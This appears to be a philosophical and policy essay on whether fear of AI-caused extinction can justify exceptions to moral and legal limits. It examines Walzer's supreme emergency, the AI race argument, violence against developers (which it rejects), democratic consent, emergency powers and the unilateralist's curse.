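A rule of precaution helps people decide how much risk to accept, but not what they may do to others to reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50% might consider sabotage, or even murder, a minor harm if it lowers that chance. The head of an AI company might use the same figure to excuse building a dangerous system, by arguing that someone worse would otherwise build it first. Both are claiming that a large enough catastrophe permits them to do something normally wrong.

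### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known defence of such exceptions. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that armies must not deliberately kill civilians except in what he calls a supreme emergency. The danger must be both imminent and far worse than an ordinary military defeat.

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. After France fell in 1940, Britain had almost no way to attack Germany except with bombers, which flew at night and could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. A Nazi victory looked close and would have been a catastrophe for all of Europe. Walzer thinks these facts could justify bombing cities, even though it meant killing civilians on purpose. By the middle of 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, and Britain's defeat was no longer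 near. But the British dropped most of their bombs after that, and they helped destroy Dresden less than three months before Germany surrendered. Walzer condemns this later bombing because Britain had other ways to win, even though the enemy was as evil as before.

Human extinction is plainly extreme enough for Walzer's standard. Imminence is harder to establish. Some forecasters think AI could outperform experts at nearly everything before 2028, but a catastrophe would require more than that ability. Imminence matters morally because it usually means people have run out of other options, whereas a danger that may be two years away leaves time to try alternatives. As Tanguay-Renaud notes, Walzer also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate.

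The philosopher Tom Sorell defends emergency exceptions more broadly. On Tanguay-Renaud's account, Sorell thinks a government may take the steps needed for its country's survival even if no human disaster threatens. He also thinks people should be lenient towards a government that does its best in a situation that others would probably handle no better. But he distinguishes between emergencies, and would not compare Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak to the Second World War.

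Tanguay-Renaud rejects the argument for leniency. People expect a police officer to be at least as level-headed in a violent emergency as a passer-by, because the officer has training and equipment. Governments have more resources, information and opportunity to plan than anyone else, so people should hold them to a higher standard. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which know more about their models than outsiders do and have had years to prepare.

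Tanguay-Renaud questions Walzer's view that governments have a special permission to override the prohibition on killing innocent people. Walzer grants them this permission because their first task is to protect the community. But Walzer also says that individuals have no right to save themselves by killing innocent people, so they have no such right to hand over to a government. And if a community's survival is important enough to justify such killing, it is unclear why only a government may do it. Tanguay-Renaud also doubts that a community matters apart from its members. In his view, a war that ended a nation's way of life but spared innocent people would not threaten anything of supreme importance.

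This criticism makes Walzer's exception harder to contain, because if anyone who could avert the disaster can claim it, so can a lone attacker. Tanguay-Renaud also accepts that one kind of emergency might defeat even absolute prohibitions, namely a threat to the possibility of human life as we know it, such as a global nuclear war. Extinction from AI would be such a threat. But Tanguay-Renaud thinks these cases are so rare, and the danger of abuse and error so great, that governments should not try to provide for them in advance.

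### When a prohibition gives way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts deontologists with people who judge acts by their consequences. Deontologists disagree about whether any prohibition is absolute. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011) gives the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists think people may override a prohibition if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe, a view known as threshold deontology. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls such a prohibition a threshold constraint because it holds only up to a certain threshold.

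This view fits many people's intuition that killing one person to save five would be wrong, but killing one to save a million might be right. But the threshold is hard to defend. A threshold of exactly a million would make killing wrong if it saved 999,999 people and right if it saved one more. A defender can reply that the boundary is vague, like the one between childhood and adulthood, and that there are still clear cases on either side.

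Extinction would be far above any plausible threshold, but nobody knows whether it will happen. One way to handle this uncertainty is to multiply the harm by its probability. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths, well above a threshold of a million. But this method would also permit killing an innocent person if doing so lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 8,200, because that would save a million people on average. People can easily convince themselves that an act would have so small an effect, and nobody could check whether they were right.

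A stricter answer is that the catastrophe must be more likely than not, and the act must probably prevent it, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not enough. But any fixed cut-off looks arbitrary. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* raises this problem for the related question of whether people may do something that might break a prohibition. Some philosophers allow it if the probability of a violation is below a set level, but it is hard to justify any particular level.

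AI companies face Tarsney's question because training a model that might kill everyone might break the prohibition on killing. If the prohibition applied only to risks above a cut-off of 5%, it would allow a company to train a model with a 4% risk. If twelve companies each did so, and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 39%.

How probable a disaster must be to justify an action probably depends on the action. Police may break down a door on a modest chance that someone inside is dying, but they may not shoot a bystander on the same evidence. A company that holds back because of a 10% risk of extinction loses time and money but violates no one's rights, while a saboteur who acts on the same risk does certain harm for an uncertain benefit. So a 10% risk can be enough to require restraint from the people creating it without being enough to permit violence against them.

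If the emergency lasts for years, whether the exception applies also depends on the period people choose to count. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over a decade is only about a 1% chance in any one year, so people can strengthen the case for the exception by counting the decade or weaken it by counting the year. A long emergency also gives people time to find other solutions, and letting them ignore a prohibition for ten years in effect abolishes it. Anyone who invokes an exception should therefore have to show every few months that the conditions still hold, which British commanders did not have to do in 1942.

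### The race argument

AI companies rarely describe their work as breaking a moral prohibition, but several of their leaders are building AI that they say could kill everyone. They usually justify this by arguing that if a careful developer doesn't build dangerous AI, a less careful one will. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, calls its work a "calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

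This race argument has three premises:

- The rival will succeed if the careful developer stays out.
- The outcome will be safer if the careful developer gets there first.
- Joining the race does not speed it up, or at least not enough to cancel the benefit.

A simple calculation shows how much the case for joining the race depends on each premise. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction if the rival builds it and a 10% risk if the careful developer does. If the careful developer joins, it has an even chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 15%. If it stays out, the risk is 20% multiplied by the chance that the rival succeeds. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if the rival would have more than a 75% chance of succeeding alone. Each later row of the table changes one of these assumptions.

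| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer joins | Chance of rival's success above which joining helps |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 75% |
| Careful developer has only a one-in-five chance of finishing first | 18% | 90% |
| Careful developer's AI carries an 18% risk | 19% | 95% |
| Joining raises both risks by a quarter | 18.75% | 94% |
| Joining raises both risks by half | 22.5% | Joining never helps |

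The race argument can be sound, then, but fairly small errors in any premise defeat it.

In January 2026, Amodei defended the premise about rivals in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he was arguing that companies must slow down, mostly by coordinating with one another. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called for slower development. Neither had agreed to stop, but their companies were less certain to race each other than Amodei had assumed in January.

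One company can achieve little by stopping alone. A summary from Fudan University describes Anthropic as holding that a pause by a single company would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, because competitors would overtake it. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects nearly everything else in Anthropic's strategy but agrees on this point. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. He concludes that governments need to stop everyone at once. The expectation that rivals will carry on is therefore at least as good a reason for a binding agreement as for joining the race.

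China is the harder case, because no American law can bind it. Amodei proposes denying authoritarian countries advanced chips, which would hold them back for a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. Anthropic says democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at about tenfold and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set America back perhaps 1–2% in the race. If these figures are roughly right, developers have time to be careful and cannot use the race to excuse skipping safety work. A one-year delay would set America back much more if it bound only American companies, but if it also bound China, there would be no rival to race against while it lasted.

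The premise that the right winner makes the outcome safer is also in dispute. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule at home does not show that a country threatens others. It points out that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. This is a fair correction, though a government that used AI to entrench itself at home might well use it abroad later. A more basic objection is that the winner's values don't matter if nobody can control the winner's AI. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence, in which case a careful developer's system would be almost as dangerous as a careless one's (the 95% row in the table).

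Developers are also poor judges of their own carefulness. Häggström worries that Amodei presents pushing forward as the only option, and that intelligence doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. He thinks Amodei's motive is probably ambition more than money. Outsiders can't verify motives, but the argument can fail even when they are good. If five companies each join the race because they sincerely believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are mistaken.

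That example also undermines the premise that joining doesn't speed up the race. Five extra companies make a large difference, even though one may make little. Yudkowsky gives the premise some support by arguing that chips are the limiting resource, so if one company failed, others would buy the chips it would have used. But companies also compete through ideas, talent and products. A leading developer shows its rivals which methods work and investors how much money there is to make. The phrase "coming regardless" implies that Anthropic has a negligible effect on the race. That assumption may have been reasonable when it was a small start-up, but is much less so now that it is one of the leaders.

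### Who created the forced choice

A similar argument appeared earlier in climate policy. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a climate scientist and Nobel laureate, revived the idea of cooling the Earth by injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block sunlight. He thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but called the hope that the world would do so "a pious wish".

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the reasoning in nine steps. In brief, governments have made little progress on emissions, so people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the environment on a global scale. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad. It will be available only if scientists start serious research soon, so they should start. The race argument has much the same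 structure. Its defenders also say that the best policy is politically impossible, so someone must prepare the lesser evil.

Gardiner's main objection is that people who expect an emergency, unlike people already in one, can still prevent it or find better ways of coping. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without asking who left the gate open, but someone who expects children to fall in should ask about the gate and build a wall. For the climate, Gardiner suggests a crash programme to develop cheap clean energy, or a stockpile of solar panels for rapid use. For AI, the equivalents include methods of checking whether a country is secretly training a large model, which would make it easier to reach an agreement to slow down.

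Preparing for a lesser evil can also make that evil more likely. Research on geoengineering might weaken the pressure to cut emissions. It would also create institutions whose purpose is to promote geoengineering, and big projects tend to get finished once they begin. An AI company that trains dangerous systems to be ready for a race acquires investors, staff and customers who want it to continue.

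Gardiner also asks who caused the forced choice. He argues that people who put others in a terrible position through their own moral failure owe them more than a bad way out of it. They may have to pay compensation or take on more serious risks themselves. This obligation would be clearer for AI than for the climate, because a climate emergency would mostly fall on later generations, whereas the companies that call the AI race unavoidable are taking part in it now. They can fairly answer that no single company created the race, but each leading company helps sustain it and should at least accept burdens that a bystander would not. Anthropic has accepted one by promising outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees.

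Even a justified choice can do moral damage. Gardiner discusses *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children will live. On one view, she did nothing wrong and should feel no guilt. Gardiner takes seriously another view, that her choice was defensible but still marred her life, and that forcing such a choice on someone is an especially grave wrong. An AI company that says it has no alternative may be forcing such a choice on governments, which might later have to choose between a dangerous American system and a dangerous foreign one.

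Gardiner shows that the argument for geoengineering research leaves out too much to be decisive, though he does not claim to have shown that the research is wrong. He asks why, if politics is so broken that every better policy is impossible, we should expect the lesser evil to go well. This question is especially awkward for the race argument, because someone who thinks governments and companies can't cooperate even to slow down should also doubt that they will handle superintelligence wisely once a careful company has built it.

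### Coercion, sabotage and violence

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon, but no one was hurt. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, the 20-year-old suspect had written a document that opposed AI, threatened Altman and spoke of advocating killing.

Some commentators blamed the warnings. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* argues that for a consistent utilitarian, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. It asks when peaceful politics would become "a moral abdication" if AI companies kept building and institutions failed. A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did not blame the AI safety community but warned that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

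The traditional tests for the use of force provide most of the answer. Force must be proportionate to the harm it prevents, likely to succeed, necessary and a last resort.

The test of proportion rules out very little here. If extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, a killing that lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 8.2 billion saves more than one life on average, and so counts as proportionate. The argument for violence can therefore look strong to someone who considers only the stakes. Most of the limits on violence have to come from the other tests.

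Violence against AI developers fails the test of likely success. Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argues that no single executive, researcher or company is essential to building it. If the researcher about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later. A ban has to apply in every country, because a data centre abroad is just as dangerous. No attacker can impose such a ban, and an attack also frightens the public and discredits the people calling for a law.

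He adds that nonviolent movements more often achieve their aims, but this is less certain. Readers replying to his essay pointed to the American Revolution as a counterexample. One reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Another answered that successful movements tend to conceal their violence, which would bias the studies. This dispute doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument about AI, which depends on how easily companies can replace people and buy chips.

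His argument has a different weakness because it rests on consequences. He deliberately argued this way, since it should persuade even readers who don't trust the morals of people like him. But a person who wrongly believed that one attack would succeed could accept all his reasoning and still carry it out. The prohibition on killing is useful for that person, because desperate people are bad at judging what violence will achieve.

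Violence also does not meet the condition of last resort. In September, five months after the attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development, so anyone who had concluded in April that persuasion was hopeless would have been wrong. People can still campaign, vote, sue and lobby, and company employees can refuse to do dangerous work. None of these is certain to succeed, but the condition requires only that people try reasonable alternatives before turning to force.

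The organisations that warn of extinction have consistently rejected violence. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups condemned it and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which drew a warning from moderators. PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

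The prohibition on damaging property is weaker than the one on harming people, so a lower chance of success might justify sabotage that harms only property. But damaging one data centre would leave the others running, and the owner could rebuild. Sabotaging software could also hurt people who had no part in the dispute, such as patients in a hospital that relied on it. An employee who secretly weakened a model might make it less predictable. The employee could avoid these harms by refusing to work on the model or by reporting the danger.

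Legal coercion differs from private attacks. Yudkowsky admits that a law against building superintelligence rests on force, but argues that people can predict lawful force and avoid it by obeying the rules. One reader objected that states can also be capricious, and that Parliament was more faithful to English law than Charles I when it went to war against him. That objection is a reason to insist on fair and public rules, but it doesn't support private attacks, which nobody can predict or avoid.

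A government that lawfully adopts the one-year delay needs no emergency exception to ordinary moral limits, since governments already stop companies from selling untested drugs. The deaths of 62 million people that year are a serious reason against the delay, but those people would die of disease and other existing causes, and the government would not have killed them. A deontologist can give this distinction weight even if a strict utilitarian can't.

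Enforcing the delay abroad could require an exception. Yudkowsky thinks the countries that sign a ban should be willing, if diplomacy fails, to destroy a secret data centre with conventional weapons, even in nuclear-armed North Korea. Unlike an attack on an executive, such a strike might succeed, because it would protect a ban that already worked elsewhere. But it could kill the people inside and start a war. To pass the same tests, governments would need strong evidence of the building's purpose and would first have to offer inspections and a chance to shut it down. A one-year delay gives them less reason to strike than a permanent ban would, since a single violation might not produce anything dangerous before the year ended.

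### Signs of a false exception

People who want an exemption from ordinary morality have an obvious motive to claim an emergency. Gardiner opens his paper with Benjamin Franklin's joke that a reasonable creature can "find or make a Reason for everything one has a mind to do". Some features of a claim of emergency can help others judge it, even if they can't tell whether the forecast behind it is right.

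An emergency exception to a moral limit is suspect if it has no end date. An exception based on the race argument has none, because a developer that wins one round has to defend its lead in the next. A developer that claims the exception is temporary should be able to say what would end it, such as a verified agreement with its main rivals.

Another sign is that nobody has examined the alternatives. Choosing the less terrible of two outcomes isn't enough. Gardiner compares this to a family that responds to climate change by building a fortified camp and training its children to fight. Fighting might be better than starving, but the family has ignored everything it could do to avoid facing that choice. A company that says it must race should be able to show which agreements it proposed, who refused them, and what it offered to give up.

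An exception is also suspicious when it benefits the person who invokes it. A developer that joins the race to protect humanity may also earn billions. Its argument may still be right, just as a doctor who is paid to operate may be right to recommend surgery, but both are reasons to want a second opinion from someone who doesn't stand to profit. Supporters of the one-year delay need the same scrutiny. A company that had fallen behind could spend the year catching up with today's best models, while the leader could keep selling its own without fear that a rival would release something better.

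## Who may decide when time is short

A decision can wrong the people it affects even if it turns out well. A surgeon does wrong by operating on a patient who has refused, even if the patient recovers. Bostrom compared superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but a heart patient chooses the operation, and nobody has asked the 8.2 billion people who would share the risk from AI. Häggström points out that even his reckless taxi driver asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge. Sam Altman has asked few, perhaps none, of the people whose lives he may be risking.

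People who want to delay AI by a year also need the authority to order the delay, and being right about the danger doesn't give them that authority. The procedures that normally grant it are slow, so people who expect an intelligence explosion are tempted to skip them.

### What would count as consent

In medicine, informed consent means that the doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could block any large project, and technological progress would stop. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because some people can't opt out.

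Häggström still thinks AI companies need some form of democratic consent from the public. Even if AI kills nobody, it is likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he considers it unjust to do this to people without a collective decision. He wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters know the subject well. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

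The need to ask people before exposing them to a risk grows with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing it, so the fact that nobody voted on cars or the internet doesn't show that superintelligence needs no consent. A company that sells a faulty car can recall it and compensate the victims. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) proposes that everyone exposed to the risk from superintelligence should get a share of the benefits as compensation. That would make the gamble fairer, but it would not give people a choice about taking the risk, and they would be compensated only if the gamble succeeded.

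Opinion polls are too weak to count as consent. According to an essay in the magazine New Humanist (2025), four in five Americans supported a 2024 California bill to regulate the largest AI models, yet it failed after intense lobbying. A vote in an elected legislature comes closer to consent, because members have to debate the measure in public and can lose their seats over it. Democracies accept most other collective risks this way. An election in which AI was a major issue would be better still. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, but candidates don't have to campaign on AI.

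Any national vote leaves out most of the people at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would expose the other 96% to a danger they had not accepted. A treaty would cover more people but take longer, and some of the governments that signed it would be dictatorships. Nobody could give everyone a say within two or three years. Still, an elected legislature's decision, especially if other governments endorsed it, would be much closer to consent than a company board's.

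Time pressure is a reason to hold a vote on superintelligence early. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If companies build one, a later vote in favour of superintelligence would prove little unless voters had equally capable AI advisers of their own.

The 62 million people who will die during a one-year delay have not consented to it either, and some would prefer to take the gamble. Their claim is weaker than that of people exposed to a new risk, because the delay would not create the dangers they face. But a legislature voting on the delay should hear from patients as well as AI researchers.

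### Emergency powers

Many constitutions let a president or prime minister act first in an emergency and seek approval later. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) describes two views of how constitutional rules should apply in emergencies. The strict view is that the rules should apply as in normal times, while the accommodation view is that a country should relax or suspend them until the emergency ends. The paper criticises the strict view.

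Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, defines the related "deference thesis" as the view that legislatures and courts should defer to the executive's policy decisions in national security emergencies. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises his and Vermeule's case for it. The president knows more about security than Congress or the courts and can act faster. Presidents make mistakes, but there is little reason to expect that judges or legislators would improve matters by stepping in. American politics already works roughly like this. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule show that Congress handed large new powers to the executive after the September 11 attacks and in the 2008 financial crisis.

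The argument about speed is strong in the case of AI, since a president could order companies to stop training within days. The argument about knowledge is weaker, because the companies hold much of the best evidence. A government without its own evaluators would depend for evidence on the companies it was trying to control.

Judicial deference would also protect orders to speed up AI development. A president who feared that China was about to build superintelligence could use emergency powers to waive safety tests and start a crash programme. Anyone who wants a president to have the power to impose the one-year delay should consider how a president with the opposite view would use it.

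Posner reports an objection from the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, who thinks executives make better choices in a crisis when rules bind them. This is plausible for AI. For example, a rule requiring a second team to repeat any alarming test could stop an official from closing an industry over a false alarm.

Lazar (2009), in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, argues that a country can temporarily concentrate power and restrict some rights and still be a liberal democracy, but that ordinary morality still applies in an emergency. She holds that keeping order is itself a value, which sometimes conflicts with rights, and that whether a particular use of emergency power is right depends on its purpose. On this view, a government could be right to halt AI training to prevent mass death, but the companies' rights would still count, so it should give its reasons and choose the mildest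 measure that would work. If the order also silenced critics of the government's AI policy, the danger from AI would not excuse that part.

Officials nearly always believe that their purposes are good, so someone else has to check their judgment. *Holmes on Emergencies* reconstructs the approach of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. He treated whether an emergency exists, and whether it has ended, as questions of fact that judges should decide for themselves, while taking officials' claims seriously as information. An article in The Dispatch argues that words such as "invasion" and "emergency" give governments unlimited power if courts let them apply those words to normal times.

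AI makes this harder because the disputed fact is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. A judge can still ask what evidence the officials had, whether they considered evidence against their view, and whether the danger would arrive before the legislature could act. Legislatures can act quickly, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. When an AI bill takes years, it is often because members disagree about it, and an emergency order would then override their disagreement as well as save time.

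An AI emergency could also last for decades. Frykholm (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*, recalls the political scientist Clinton Rossiter's warning that nuclear weapons had created a "chronic emergency", which would lead people to surrender more and more power to presidents and prime ministers. Knowledge of how to build dangerous AI won't disappear either, so a government could always find a reason to keep its emergency powers.

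### Deliberating before the emergency

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry thinks speed and consent can go together. Since the Second World War, she argues, American presidents have ignored the constitutional rule that Congress declares war, and the usual excuse is that modern weapons leave no time to ask. In 2002, Scarry tested this "argument from speed" against two of the planes hijacked on September 11. The military had 55 minutes between Flight 77's loss of radio contact and its crash into the Pentagon. For the last 20 minutes the government knew for certain that hijackers had the plane, because a passenger had telephoned the Justice Department, but it still could not stop them. On Flight 93, passengers learned by phone about the attacks in New York, checked the story with several people, agreed on a plan, voted and attacked the hijackers, all in about 23 minutes. They could also consent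 to risking their own lives, which a fighter pilot could not do for them.

This example supports less than Scarry wants it to. Knight replies that nobody knows whether the passengers got into the cockpit and caused the crash. In *Democracy Won't Help*, Kahn points out that nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or the anthrax letters. He also doubts that the public would restrain a president, since voters usually turn against a war only once it is failing. His point about deliberation applies even more strongly to AI, because people endangered by a training run may not know it is taking place, whereas the passengers could see the hijackers.

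Scarry makes a better argument in a 2011 interview with David Johnson. People can deliberate before an emergency and build their conclusions into procedures that let them act fast. A surgeon in a crisis may have to invent one step, but will have rehearsed the other nine. Honig's *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (2014) collects examples from Scarry's work. Communities in Saskatchewan sign mutual-aid contracts that specify who will bring which tool to a flood or fire, so that they don't all bring the same one. Fewer people die of cardiac arrest where many have learned CPR, because bystanders act without waiting for an expert.

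A legislature could pass a law now that describes the danger signs, names an official who may halt AI training when they appear, and limits the first halt to, say, 60 days. The official could then act within hours, using a power that elected representatives had debated for months. Companies could rehearse the shutdown, and the government could find out whether it would notice a hidden training run.

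Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so nobody can rehearse for one as surgeons rehearse for familiar operations. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary rules, Amodei warns that a company that fixes a list of safety requirements for future models may devote 95% of its effort to requirements that hardly matter, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. A law passed in advance should therefore settle who decides, on what kind of evidence and for how long, but leave the technical tests easy to change.

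Planning also fails if the government doesn't want to see the danger. Honig contrasts Scarry's approach with that of ACT UP, the activist group that protested against official neglect of AIDS in the 1980s. Its members had no emergency plan to follow and had to force the government to act. A law on AI emergencies should leave people free to protest, publish and report dangers, since officials may be the last to recognise them.

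Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think governments will need either to make and enforce global decisions much faster than treaties allow, or to slow AI development until ordinary procedures can keep up. The one-year delay would do the latter. Even if safety researchers learned little from it, legislatures could use the time to decide what should happen next.

### When any one company can act alone

Emergency powers give one office a great deal of control. AI development now has the opposite problem, because several companies can each take a dangerous step without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many dangerous steps even if everyone means well.

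Suppose that ten labs are each able to take a step that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one lab takes it is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65%

In this example, the most optimistic lab decides for everyone, though nobody is greedy or unusually careless. With more labs, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth. To bring the combined risk down to 10%, each lab would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%.

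Australia's rabbits show how this happens. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They suggest three ways to follow it. First, labs can share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. Second, if labs can't talk to each other, each can demand stronger evidence than it would if it were the only lab. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of a project's value, but each of four should act only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Third, labs can keep their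 own opinions but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, but a vote is better because it also corrects individual mistakes.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of labs that must agree, assuming each lab also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous.

| Labs that must agree | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Chance that a safe step does not |
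|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | under 0.01% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 9 of 10 | under 0.01% | 26% |
| 10 of 10 | under 0.01% | 65% |

Requiring everyone's agreement reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic lab then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the permanent members' vetoes in the UN Security Council. A worldwide delay could be blocked in the same way. If ten countries all had to take part and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the delay would have a 65% chance of failing. It would be more robust if it needed only the few countries that have most of the computing power.

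The figures in the table are correct only if the labs' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together, and the risk would be 10% no matter how many labs had to agree. AI companies use similar training methods and often similar tests, so a vote among them would be much less reliable than the table suggests. Their commercial interest in going ahead would make it even less reliable.

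If only those able to take the step could vote, a company that gave up training frontier models because it thought them too dangerous would lose its vote. That would make a decision to go ahead more likely. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone affected should vote, and they see a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result.

Deferring to the group can be a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* generally favours acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that in the past a strong habit of obedience may have made people too reluctant to do it. Where that habit survives, as it may inside a secretive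 company, their principle of deferring to the group would make matters worse. An employee should not need most colleagues to agree before reporting a danger.

The principle is also unnecessary where later checks catch mistakes. For example, Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. He thinks people should worry about the curse mainly with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as a case of all three.

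### Companies, governments and fear

If no company should decide alone, the companies might decide together. They could agree far sooner than a legislature could pass a law. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to pass a law, long enough for AI to go from a toy to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses". He thought even the governments that had begun to act were at least a year behind.

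But he wrote that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he accepted that lawmaking is often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers. He proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. The power to block would apply to a model's release, after testing. The one-year delay would need a separate law because it would stop training, whatever the tests showed.

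In his September essay on pacing, Amodei put more weight on companies' own commitments. In a sharp reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks company heads should not set the pace, because they can revise their commitments whenever these become inconvenient and the rules they propose tend to suit their own companies.

Karpf concentrates on Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like the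 one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge fraud.

Karpf overstates the case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei called for binding law in his June essay. But Karpf is right about authority. METR's evaluators could work inside Anthropic only because the company let them, and the company decided how much of their evidence the public could see. A promise of access can produce useful information before any law exists, but it gives the public no power to stop anything.

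Government control has its own dangers, which the New Humanist essay examines. It accepts that governments should act on AI but warns that democracies suspend freedoms in a panic, and that the laws they pass often outlast it. In a future panic, experts might dismiss public input, judicial review and expiry dates on laws as luxuries because extinction would be irreversible. The essay cites a call by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly", and objects that speed leaves little room for public debate.

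The essay warns about what might happen and gives no example of a government abusing an AI emergency law. It notes that the British and American AI safety institutes, which neither country's legislature created, could only make recommendations. It also describes the opposite failure, in which lobbying leaves the law too weak. But it doesn't say what a government should do if proper debate would take longer than the danger allows. Having legislators debate the law in advance, as Scarry suggests, is a better answer than trusting the experts or waiting.

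### Safeguards to look for

The Roman Republic limited the term and powers of its emergency office, the dictatorship. According to Azure (2007), a consul appointed a dictator on the Senate's recommendation, for six months at most. The dictator had little power over constitutional matters and needed other officials to approve his spending. The Romans used the office dozens of times over more than four centuries. It became a means of one-man rule when Julius Caesar took it for life.

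A reader can check any proposal for emergency action on AI for similar limits. The table applies them to the one-year delay.

| Safeguard | Question to ask | For the one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which existing law gives this person the power? | A new law, or an advance law whose conditions officials can show to be met |
| Stated limits | What does the order forbid, and what does it leave alone? | It covers training more capable models, but not the use of existing ones, research on them or criticism of the policy |
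| Review | Who outside the government checks the evidence, and how often? | Independent evaluators report to the legislature every three months |
| Expiry date | What happens if nobody does anything? | Training may resume after a year unless the legislature votes again |
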